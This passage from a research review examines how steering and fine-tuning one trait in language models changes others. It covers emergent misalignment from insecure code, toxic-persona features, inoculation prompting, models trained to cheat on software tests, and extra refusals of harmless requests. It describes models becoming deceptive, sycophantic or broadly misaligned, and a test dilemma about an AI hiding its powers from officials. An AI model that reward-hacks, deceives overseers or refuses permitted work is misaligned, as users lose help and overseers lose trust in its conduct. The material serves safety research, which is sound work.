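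The direction that best detects a trait may not be the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three post-trained models. They compared directions ranging from the plain difference between two averages, as in a persona vector, to versions that give less weight to entries that vary widely for unrelated reasons. They set the steering strengths so that every direction disturbed neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best steering directions were closer to the plain difference than the best detecting directions were. Giving noisy entries less weight helps detection, but the trait may act partly through those entries.

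Still, there is direct evidence that co-occurrence in text can create a coupling. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about an invented character called Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. When they prompted the model to explain things like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers to relevant questions, compared with zero without the documents. The two behaviours have no obvious link in meaning or style, so the link must have come from the character. They report that steering can also bring out such coupled behaviours.

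### Opposite signs

Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. One plausible reason is that a thorough answer covers what is unknown along with everything else, while an answer focused on uncertainty may omit other details. These reversals do not look like chance results, because a stricter test of both effects at once confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-signed pairs that Ong and colleagues could check.

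A correlation or cosine can't correctly predict both effects in such a pair, because its value is the same whichever behaviour the researcher steers. A positive value gives the wrong sign for the effect of steering uncertainty, and a negative value gives the wrong sign for the effect of steering thoroughness. Turning a correlation into a slope doesn't help, because that changes the size of the prediction but not its sign.

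An asymmetric forecast needs two directions per behaviour, one for changing it and one for detecting it. Suppose activations have two entries, and the vectors are as follows:

| Behaviour | Steering direction | Detecting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Admitting uncertainty | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Steering thoroughness changes the uncertainty score by 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. Steering uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1. Steering each behaviour still raises its own score by 1, and the cosine between the two steering directions is zero.

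Even though the effects are asymmetric, a symmetric map could predict the sign of most of them. If it were right for both effects in every same-signed pair and for one of the two in every opposite-signed pair, it would be right for 87% to 91% of the effects in these pairs. Direction similarity predicts the effects much less accurately than a symmetric measure could. The plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in couplings for behaviours held out of the fit. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but Ong and colleagues could identify it as the best only after measuring the couplings. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, showed no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusals, so a low cosine is not evidence that the vector is safe.

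### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix from ordinary answers. For each behaviour they trained a probe, a direction r that estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also trained a propagation map W, a matrix that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast for steering A and measuring B is

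predicted effect = (W × v_A) · r_B

The map estimates what the steering push will become four or five layers later, and the probe estimates the score the judge would give the result. Training both took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 steered answers.

To test the forecasts, Ong and colleagues held out one steered behaviour at a time and correlated its predicted effects with the measured ones. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

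| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | Steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered answers | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | Unsteered answers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Average effect on each behaviour | Measured matrix | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Effects of the most similar steered behaviour | Measured matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

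Measurement noise would limit even a perfect forecast to a correlation between 0.83 and 0.91. Across all 67 behaviours, the full method's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Ong and colleagues also checked the signs of the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest. The method got 68% to 78% of them right, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

That result is useful, but the plain cosine predicted the sign nearly as well, at 66% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant where both methods could make a forecast. The probes have a clearer advantage in coverage, because they also work for behaviours without a usable steering direction. The forecasts also missed most of the large effects that a developer would worry about. The top tenth of predictions contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although the sign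 was right for at least 90% of those.

The size of an effect depends mostly on which behaviour the researcher measures. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and each behaviour's average response to steering in other directions identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. A developer could therefore predict the direction of a change with one method and its size from a record of how easily each trait changes.

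The probes are the weak point. Replacing the map's estimate with the measured change in activations helped noticeably in only one model. But when Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to measured steering effects, the correlations for held-out behaviours rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes trained on ordinary text can extract.

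A cross-effect matrix also describes only the effects of steering one trait at a time. Zeng and colleagues steered two traits at once in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In some pairs, both traits ended more than 20 points below the level each had reached when steered alone, but this never happened when the model already showed one of the traits by default. Adding two rows of a matrix could therefore predict the effects of a combined change poorly.

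### What a base-model version would need

The 67 behaviours describe how an assistant handles requests, and many make little sense for a character in a novel. A matrix for a base model would need traits such as honesty and cruelty, and openings that give characters a chance to show them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues supply much of the method: third-person prompts, a judge adapted to base-model text, and steering strengths scaled to the size of the activations. However, they measured each vector's effect only on its own trait. The format of the test also affected their results. An evil vector extracted from character descriptions raised evil scores by 21.5 points in dialogues and by 6.7 in stories.

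In the closest existing measurement of cross-effects in base models, *The Assistant Axis* steered Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant. Besides calling themselves kind or helpful more often, Gemma's speakers described themselves as less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's called themselves creative or curious less often. Steering in one direction thus changed several traits, and different ones in each model, though self-descriptions may not match behaviour.

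With 20 traits and Ong and colleagues' design, a full matrix would take 20 × 96 × 20 = 38,400 short texts. The researcher would also have to decide when to start steering. Steering towards hostility from the first word may lead the model to write a hostile character with the other traits such characters usually have. Starting after a long life story would test whether an established character becomes less honest when made more hostile. If only the early start reproduced the correlations found among sampled personas, the traits would seem to go together because of which character the model writes, not because one trait directly affects the other.

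## Does fine-tuning act like conditioning on a persona?

The third premise of the forecasting argument is that training a model on a behaviour narrows its population of personas to those that would behave that way. If so, a developer can calculate the side effects of fine-tuning from the personas and the training data alone.

### The conditioning formula

Let P(c) be the share of persona c in the population before training, and let B(c) be its level of some untrained trait, such as hostility. Let L(c) be the likelihood of the training data under that persona, meaning the probability that the persona would give those answers to those prompts. Bayes' rule then gives each persona a new share:

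P(c | data) = P(c) × L(c) / E[L]

Here E[L] is the average likelihood across the original population. The average of B after training is E[B × L] / E[L], and subtracting the original average E[B] gives

expected change in B = Cov(B, L) / E[L]

Cov(B, L) is positive if personas with more of trait B are also more likely to produce the training data. So the side effect of fine-tuning on a dataset depends on how B varies with the likelihood of that dataset, whereas a trait map shows how B varies with another trait.

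The correlation r between traits A and B is a good substitute for the formula if the likelihood depends on the persona only through the trained trait A, and the average of B changes linearly with A. The formula then reduces to the earlier rule, r × change in A. Real data usually violate the first condition, because an answer reveals more about its author than one trait. For example, rude replies in legal English and in teenage slang both train rudeness, but different kinds of people write them.

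### Four personas who write insecure code

Suppose a model has only four personas, and a developer trains it on one answer that contains a security hole. The numbers are invented. Hostility is the probability that a persona gives a hostile answer to an unrelated question.

| Persona | Share before | Likelihood of the answer | Hostility | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
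| Joking | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Incompetent | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Malicious | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Average hostility before training is 0.065. The average likelihood is 0.072 and the covariance is about 0.0248, so hostility should rise by 0.0248 / 0.072 ≈ 0.345, to about 0.41. Nearly all of the rise comes from the malicious persona, although it still makes up less than half the population.

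The kind of flaw also matters. If only a skilled programmer could have hidden the hole, the incompetent persona's likelihood might be 0.02, and hostility would rise to 0.53. If the hole is a beginner's slip, with a likelihood of 0.60 for the incompetent persona and 0.20 for the malicious one, hostility would reach only 0.15. A trait map with a single entry for "writes insecure code" would give the same forecast in every case. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a similar unevenness in real training data, with some harmful examples causing much more misalignment than others and the most influential examples depending on the model.

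If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all four personas might supply it with the same probability. L is then constant, so its covariance with hostility is zero and training should change nothing. This is how the conditioning view explains Betley and colleagues' result with the security-course version of their data.

### From one example to thousands

With n similar and independent examples, the likelihood becomes L(c)ⁿ, and the malicious persona soon takes over:

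| Number of examples | Share of the malicious persona | Average hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Real fine-tunes have much weaker effects than the invented case, where a single example produces a misalignment rate of 41%. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% after 6,000 examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and between 17% and 35% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

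Part of the gap may arise because malicious people often behave well. A saboteur has good reason to be friendly when the conversation is not about code, so a hostility of 0.90 may be too high. But strict Bayesian updating also gives the wrong answer when the user asks for insecure code. Suppose a careful persona supplies the code 90% of the time when asked, and a malicious one 91% of the time. Over 6,000 examples, this difference would multiply the odds of the malicious persona by more than 10²⁸. Fine-tuning on the classroom data would then make a model thoroughly malicious, but it does not.

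Fine-tuning changes a model in small steps, and the total change depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the evidence. If training could alter only the personas' shares, each step would favour the same personas as Bayes' rule does, but usually by much less. A researcher can imitate this by raising the likelihoods to a small power. In the four-persona example, a total power of 0.5 (half an example's worth of evidence) gives a hostility of 0.21, close to the real rates. But the right power has to come from earlier fine-tunes, so the formula alone cannot predict the size of a side effect.

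Unlike an update by Bayes' rule, the result of fine-tuning also depends on the order of the examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code then removed almost all of the measured misalignment. If every example counted equally, 120 good examples would have had little effect against 6,000 bad ones.

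### Persona features

The best internal evidence for conditioning is a feature for morally questionable characters that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in GPT-4o and called the "toxic persona" feature. They compared activations before and after harmful fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activation had increased most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The increase in this feature's activation also distinguished every misaligned fine-tuned model they examined from every aligned one.

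The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, before the standard tests detected any misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of a health dataset or 75% of a code dataset. On the conditioning view, the toxic persona was already becoming more probable but was not yet probable enough to determine many answers.

Different datasets also seem to favour different characters. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. This fits the likelihood formula, because someone who says never to see a doctor is more likely to be joking than someone who gives a plausible but wrong dose. The comparison of absurd answers used only one training run per dataset.

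Vetter and colleagues found similar changes in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and features for refusal and the Assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than any of their fine-tunes produced. But only a fifth of the features they steered caused misalignment. Most of the features that changed most during training had no obvious connection with alignment, so fine-tuning evidently changes much besides the choice of persona.

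They also searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on this human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. The conditioning view could explain this difference, because novelists who describe villains are usually not villains themselves, so their stories are weak evidence about the Assistant's character. The question-and-answer format or the style of model-written text could also be responsible, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

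Evidence also suggests that harmful datasets do not all lead to the same persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. The two datasets may have selected different kinds of villain. That would be consistent with conditioning, but a developer could not then use one general "misaligned persona" to forecast the effects of both datasets.

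### Inoculation prompting

Conditioning also suggests that developers might prevent side effects by giving the training answers an innocent explanation. In inoculation prompting, developers train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with GPT-4.1, using maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

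The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheated on tasks, and the third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Even the third caused some misalignment without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malign intent from all three datasets, and that the instruction accounts for it. In terms of the formula, the instruction makes the likelihoods more equal, because even a well-meaning persona might write bad answers when told to act maliciously.

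*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much an instruction explains by the change it makes in an answer's log-probability before training:

log P(answer | prompt with the instruction) − log P(answer | ordinary prompt)

If an instruction makes the training answers much more likely, those answers are weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicit the trait more strongly before training also prevent it better afterwards, a result cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026). Tan and colleagues also found that a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but did not mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment.

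These results also fit an account that does not involve personas. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. The two accounts make different predictions for an instruction that specifies only the length and format of the answer. Such an instruction would make the insecure code less surprising under every persona, so on Tan and colleagues' account the side effect should shrink. Conditioning would predict no reduction if the instruction multiplied every persona's likelihood by the same factor, because Cov(B, L) / E[L] would stay the same.

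Inoculation can also leave misalignment behind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes bringing it back with harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation instruction in form, including some with the opposite meaning. Even a GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version of the insecure code showed misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. If the likelihoods had been exactly equal, no misalignment would have remained. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back most of the suppressed behaviour put the model in a hidden state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity in wording or meaning predicted the behaviour's return less well.

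### How far the change spreads

The formula assumes that a persona behaves consistently wherever it appears. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% with 20% insecure code. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers could still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained coding cues. The quick recovery that Wang and colleagues saw may therefore have been partly due to testing without such cues.

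These results are consistent with conditioning if a hypothesis about the Assistant can include the context, as in "helpful in conversation, malicious in code". That hypothesis explains a mixed dataset better than the hypothesis that the Assistant is always helpful or always malicious. But the developer also needs to know how far a trained character will extend beyond the training context, which Cov(B, L) does not measure.

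The spread seems to weaken gradually with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the nearer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the correlation, since they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. Changing the format of the data, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

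Li and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out a complete switch to an evil persona, because models prompted to be evil did not show it. Their correlation averaged −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the contrast is less clear than the average suggests. A persona tied to a context would also fade with distance from that context.

To explain why some trained behaviours spread to more contexts than others, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas, which particular prompts call up. In their account, training under a prompt close to the default persona changes that persona, so the new behaviour appears everywhere. Training under a more distant prompt mainly changes a local persona.

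To test this, they fine-tuned two models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' mistakes, and passing visible software tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour separately under each of 15 system prompts, making 120 fine-tunes across the two models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's average activations from their default. This distance correlated with narrowness at 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four behaviours.

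They then deliberately changed the distance by training Qwen3-4B on ordinary web text to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would without one. When they later trained it to cheat on software tests under that prompt, the cheating spread completely to other prompts, and the gap fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1. Matching two personas other than the mentor and the default to each other had no reliable effect.

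These experiments are good evidence that a developer can estimate in advance how far a trained behaviour will spread. They don't show which other traits will change, because Zhao and colleagues measured only the behaviour they had trained. Their distance measure may reflect a prompt's topic and wording as well as its persona. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that unsafe behaviour spreads less when training changes only the later layers, which the conditioning formula gives no reason to expect.

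### Changes to the personas themselves

Conditioning changes how likely each persona is but leaves the persona itself as it was. So if fine-tuning acts like conditioning, a tuned model asked to play a tour guide should give the guide the same opinions as before. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this by having 100 personas each answer 30 questions about moral values ten times. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

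Across four model families, fine-tuning on insecure code increased the differences between the personas' average answers by 70% and reduced the stability of repeated answers by 75%. Fine-tuning on secure code also reduced stability, by 60%, so much of the instability seems to come from fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o made no mistakes on a lookup task with the same answer format, so it had not simply lost the ability to follow instructions.

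The tuned models' answers outside role-play are harder to reconcile with conditioning. Most of the insecure models strongly endorsed all the moral values, whereas the original models gave care and fairness low ratings when they played toxic characters. At least on this questionnaire, the misaligned Assistant did not resemble the toxic characters that training had supposedly selected.

The evidence from activations is weaker. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, 1,000 personas varied along 10.5% fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but the difference averaged only half a point across all layers. An informal comparison on smaller models found the opposite, with personas varying along more dimensions after every fine-tune, including harmless ones.

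Collapse and conditioning can happen together. If each persona's trait level changes from B(c) to B′(c), then

total change in B = Cov(B, L) / E[L] + average of B′(c) − B(c) over the new shares

A trait map made before training can help predict only the first term. Fine-tuning on harmless data from the same domain could roughly estimate the second, although the insecure code changed GPT-4o's personas considerably more than the secure code did.

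### Couplings that training puts in

A developer can also create a link between traits that no character in the pre-training text would suggest. In one experiment, an adapter trained on bad financial advice made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct broadly misaligned. The experimenter froze this adapter and trained the model's own weights, using examples that expressed a love of owls when the adapter was attached and normal answers when it was detached. The experimenter then discarded the adapter and trained a new one on the financial data. With the new adapter, the model named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. New adapters trained on two other harmful datasets gave rates of 64.2% and 74.2%.

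The transfer to other datasets supports the idea that different kinds of bad advice put a model in a similar state, perhaps a shared misaligned persona. But a trait map made from personas sampled from the base model would not link financial misconduct with owls, so the forecast would fail even if fine-tuning acted exactly like conditioning.

The same method can weaken an existing link. Over five rounds, the experimenter trained the model to cancel the broad effects of harmful medical adapters. Broad misalignment from new financial adapters then fell from 50.9% to 26%, while the rate of bad financial advice stayed at about 90%. Ordinary post-training might change such links by accident, which is another reason to check a base model's trait map against the post-trained model.

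### Reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence for conditioning comes from training on written examples. A common form of reinforcement learning raises a model's score while penalising changes from the original model. Its ideal result also has the form of Bayes' rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty, and L(c) becomes the average of exp(score / β) over persona c's answers. Training mostly shifts weight between existing personas when the penalty is strong. If the penalty is weak, the highest-scoring answers dominate, even if hardly any persona would have written them, and the correlations among ordinary personas predict the side effects of training poorly.

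In their account of the persona selection model, Marks, Lindsey and Olah raise a related worry that as developers scale up post-training, language models might learn goal-directed behaviour that draws little on the personas learned in pretraining. Networks have already learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning with no human examples, and so without any persona to draw on. Marks and colleagues think this is more likely to happen in language models if training moves into settings far from human conversation, such as running factories from sensor readings.

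They also give reasons to expect personas to remain important. Adapting an existing character is a simple way for a model to fit training that consists largely of dialogues, and newer models learn about AI assistants from text describing earlier ones. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but the authors did not find that their view became worse at predicting behaviour. This is their impression of a view they favour, and they accept that the view could become much less useful.

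Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The models became broadly misaligned, even though a score conveys far less information than a written answer. This suggests that training drew on something the models already contained. A "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" sometimes appeared in their written reasoning. But when the researchers trained models that cheated on real programming tasks, those models became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned.

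In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, inoculation prompting was also less reliable under reinforcement learning. Ordinary training led Qwen3-4B to cheat on 42% to 55% of programming problems, depending on the prompt. With inoculation, it still cheated on 23% to 45%, and the rate varied widely between runs. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's default answers kept cheating to at most 0.2% and preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

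A more direct test would be to save a model at several points during a long run of reinforcement learning, give each saved version the same small fine-tune, and compare the side effects with the predictions of a single trait map from the base model. If reinforcement learning weakens the inherited personas, the predictions should be less accurate for later versions.

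## What training one trait does to the others

Any trait map has to be scored against measurements of how training one trait changes the others. To get these measurements, a researcher fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each trait and then scores every copy on every trait. The results form a table with a row for each trained trait and a column for each measured one. The diagonal entries show how well the training instilled its target trait, and the other entries show its side effects.

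The table needs a control fine-tune, because training changes a model even when it targets no trait. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for dishonesty, and 22 after training on hostile replies. If a copy trained on neutral replies by the same method and for the same number of steps scores 16, half of the rise has nothing to do with hostility. The coupling is therefore

effect of A on B = B after training on A − B after the control fine-tune

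Dividing this by the change in A, calculated the same way, lets us compare traits that training instilled to different degrees. Betley and colleagues used such a control in their insecure-code study. A GPT-4o trained on very similar prompts with secure answers showed no misalignment on any of their tests. Controls for personality training have given less clear results.

### Ten adapters for five traits

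Baines and colleagues, who extracted four factors from an assistant's conversations, also trained two adapters for each of the "big five" traits, one to raise it and one to lower it. They used a version of Open Character Training, a public method that starts from a "constitution", a list of first-person statements describing a character. Each constitution described someone high or low on one trait who does not vary on the other four. A teacher model wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the student model to favour the preferred ones. In a second stage, the student trained on its own reflections and conversations in character.

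In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every adapter changed its target trait more than any other trait. The other traits also changed, even though the constitutions were written to keep them unchanged. When Baines and colleagues combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, those two traits were close to the levels each adapter had produced alone. The combined effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

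Changing agreeableness also affected safety. Lowering it made Llama comply with harmful requests more often, the opposite of what a developer who thinks of agreeable people as compliant would have predicted. The constitution's definition of agreeableness did include compliance, but it also included altruism. Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks less successful but led to more refusals of harmless requests. Adding the high-conscientiousness adapter, which had only small effects by itself, preserved the resistance to jailbreaks and removed most of the extra refusals.

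The control adapter came from the same pipeline, with a constitution that specified no variation on any of the five traits. Baines and colleagues tested it on wrongful apologies, where a user disputes a correct answer and the model apologises for a mistake it did not make. The control changed the rate of these apologies almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Without the control, they would have attributed the effect to agreeableness, when most of it came from the training procedure. The control may not be neutral, since an instruction to be average in every respect also describes a character.

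Subtracting the shared effect from the weights does not seem to work. Baines and colleagues found a dimension in weight space that cleanly separated the original model from all ten adapters. This dimension looked like a by-product of the pipeline, but shifting the adapters along it to remove the by-product also destroyed the traits.

### One trait, two sets of training data

*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026), a set of unpublished project notes, gives a full numerical table for another model, Qwen3.5-4B. The notes describe ten adapters trained from the constitutions of Baines and colleagues, using only the DPO stage. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 7, with "intellect" in place of openness. In the table, +50 means a trait moved halfway from its original score to the top of the scale, and −50 means it moved halfway to the bottom.

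| Trained to be | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More extraverted | 64 | 39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Less extraverted | −21 | −4 | −9 | 27 | −6 |
| More agreeable | 7 | 60 | −26 | 19 | −27 |
| Less agreeable | −11 | −36 | −10 | 1 | −10 |
| More conscientious | −4 | −5 | 35 | 8 | −8 |
| Less conscientious | −20 | −7 | −48 | −33 | −27 |
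| More stable | −7 | −8 | −6 | 10 | −15 |
| Less stable | −12 | 0 | −22 | −26 | −16 |
| More open | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | 68 |
| Less open | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | −23 |

Eight of the ten adapters moved their own trait most. The exceptions were the adapters for low extraversion and high stability.

All eight adapters that did not target conscientiousness lowered it, by an average of about 20, and all eight that did not target intellect lowered intellect by about 17. The model became less conscientious whether it was trained to be more extraverted or less. A correlation between the two traits cannot predict this, because it implies that raising and lowering extraversion have opposite effects on conscientiousness. The drop looks like a general effect of the training. The original model's high scores, about 5.6 out of 7 on both conscientiousness and intellect, may also have left more room to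 fall than to rise.

If the two extraversion adapters were equally strong, the average of their effects on conscientiousness, (−35 − 9) / 2 = −22, would estimate the general effect, and half the difference, (−35 + 9) / 2 = −13, would estimate the effect of extraversion itself. But one adapter moved extraversion three times as far as the other, relative to how far each could have moved it, so a separate control would be safer.

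The notes also include results for adapters trained on single adjectives, ten of them for the high end of extraversion. Those ten lowered agreeableness by 12 on average, while the adapter trained from the extraversion constitution raised it by 39. The model, judge and test prompts were the same. One possible reason for the difference is that a constitution can describe an extravert as warm and sociable, while an adjective such as "bold" doesn't imply warmth. Each entry in the table comes from one adapter and 24 answers, so small changes are weak evidence, but a gap of 51 points is hard to dismiss.

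A trait map with a single entry for extraversion and agreeableness would be wrong about one of these two fine-tunes. As with insecure code, the label doesn't describe the training data precisely enough, so the developer has to score the data itself on several traits.

### Eleven characters scored with EigenBench

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) covers a wider range of characters. It scores eleven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained from a constitution for a different trait, on all eleven constitutions. The traits are goodness, humour, impulsiveness, love, mathematical thinking, misalignment, nonchalance, poeticism, remorse, sarcasm and sycophancy.

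The scores come from EigenBench, a method in which models judge one another. The pool also includes the original Qwen model, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, two models answer a moral dilemma involving AI, and a third decides which answer fits a given constitution better, without knowing which models wrote them. From many such choices EigenBench estimates a matrix T, whose entries record how much each judge favours each model. The final scores t satisfy

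t = tT

so judges that themselves score highly on a constitution have more influence on the result. The method then converts the scores to an Elo scale, like the one used in chess:

Elo of model j = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × tⱼ)

where N is the number of models. A lead of 140 Elo points means that a model's score t is about 2.2 times as high.

Training raised the target trait by 156 points on average. Sycophancy rose most, by 241, and goodness least, by 15. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one, lowered goodness. *Side Effects of Character Training* attributes this to saturation, since Qwen's developers had already trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and almost any further change would make it less so. The table compares each character with the original model but not with a neutral fine-tune, so it doesn't show how much of the loss training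 of any kind would have caused.

Training for sarcasm had the most worrying side effect. The sarcasm-trained model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained to be misaligned gained only 115. Misalignment training also raised sarcasm by 52 points. Three versions of a larger Qwen model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, also scored higher on sarcasm and lower on goodness. Wang and colleagues similarly found that sarcasm features became more active in GPT-4o after training on obviously bad advice.

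The judges may have exaggerated the link. In one dilemma, another AI offers to help a traffic-control system hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcasm-trained model responded to the offer with mock delight and compared the system to a traffic dictator. That answer condemns the plan if read as irony, but a judge that took it literally would score it as enthusiasm for deceiving officials. EigenBench also gives the most weight to the most misaligned models when scoring misalignment, and there is little reason to trust their judgement.

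A training coupling depends on the amount of training as well as the pair of traits. When the researchers scored versions of the loving character saved during training, its scores on the other constitutions shifted from one version to the next, and its goodness score had already fallen during the DPO stage.

### Trained and prompted characters

*Side Effects of Character Training* also filled in the table by giving the original model each of the eleven constitutions as a system prompt. This takes much less compute than training, but the results differed in important ways. The link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared, because the judges saw the prompted sarcasm as a performance. With the misalignment prompt, the model scored higher on goodness than with no prompt, because it responded by defending ethical conduct. The mathematical prompt lowered the mathematical score by 26 points,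 while training had raised it by 223.

A developer who relied on prompts would therefore have missed the most serious side effect in the table. Safety training makes some persona vectors harder to extract, and it can also make a model show the opposite of the trait it was prompted to show.

Prompts can also hide the side effects of training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers took models trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned and tested them with prompts for the same three characters. A loving prompt suppressed most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour in the model trained to be misaligned, while prompts barely changed the behaviour of the model trained to be loving.

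*BIG5-CHAT*, a 2024 preprint published in 2025, compared training with prompting as ways to give models "big five" personality traits. The trained models were Llama models fine-tuned on 100,000 dialogues intended to reflect how people with different personalities write. Their trait correlations were closer to human ones than those of the prompted models. This could mean that training is a more natural way to produce a personality, or only that the dialogues already contained the human correlations, as happens when researchers assign personas traits that correlate realistically.

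### Training beneficial traits

Fine-tuning can also have good side effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations designed to reward fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. The control model started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on standard data.

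The trained model averaged 0.61 on held-out tests of the trained traits, while the control averaged 0.41. The trained model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other researchers had built independently, on topics such as deception, scheming and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

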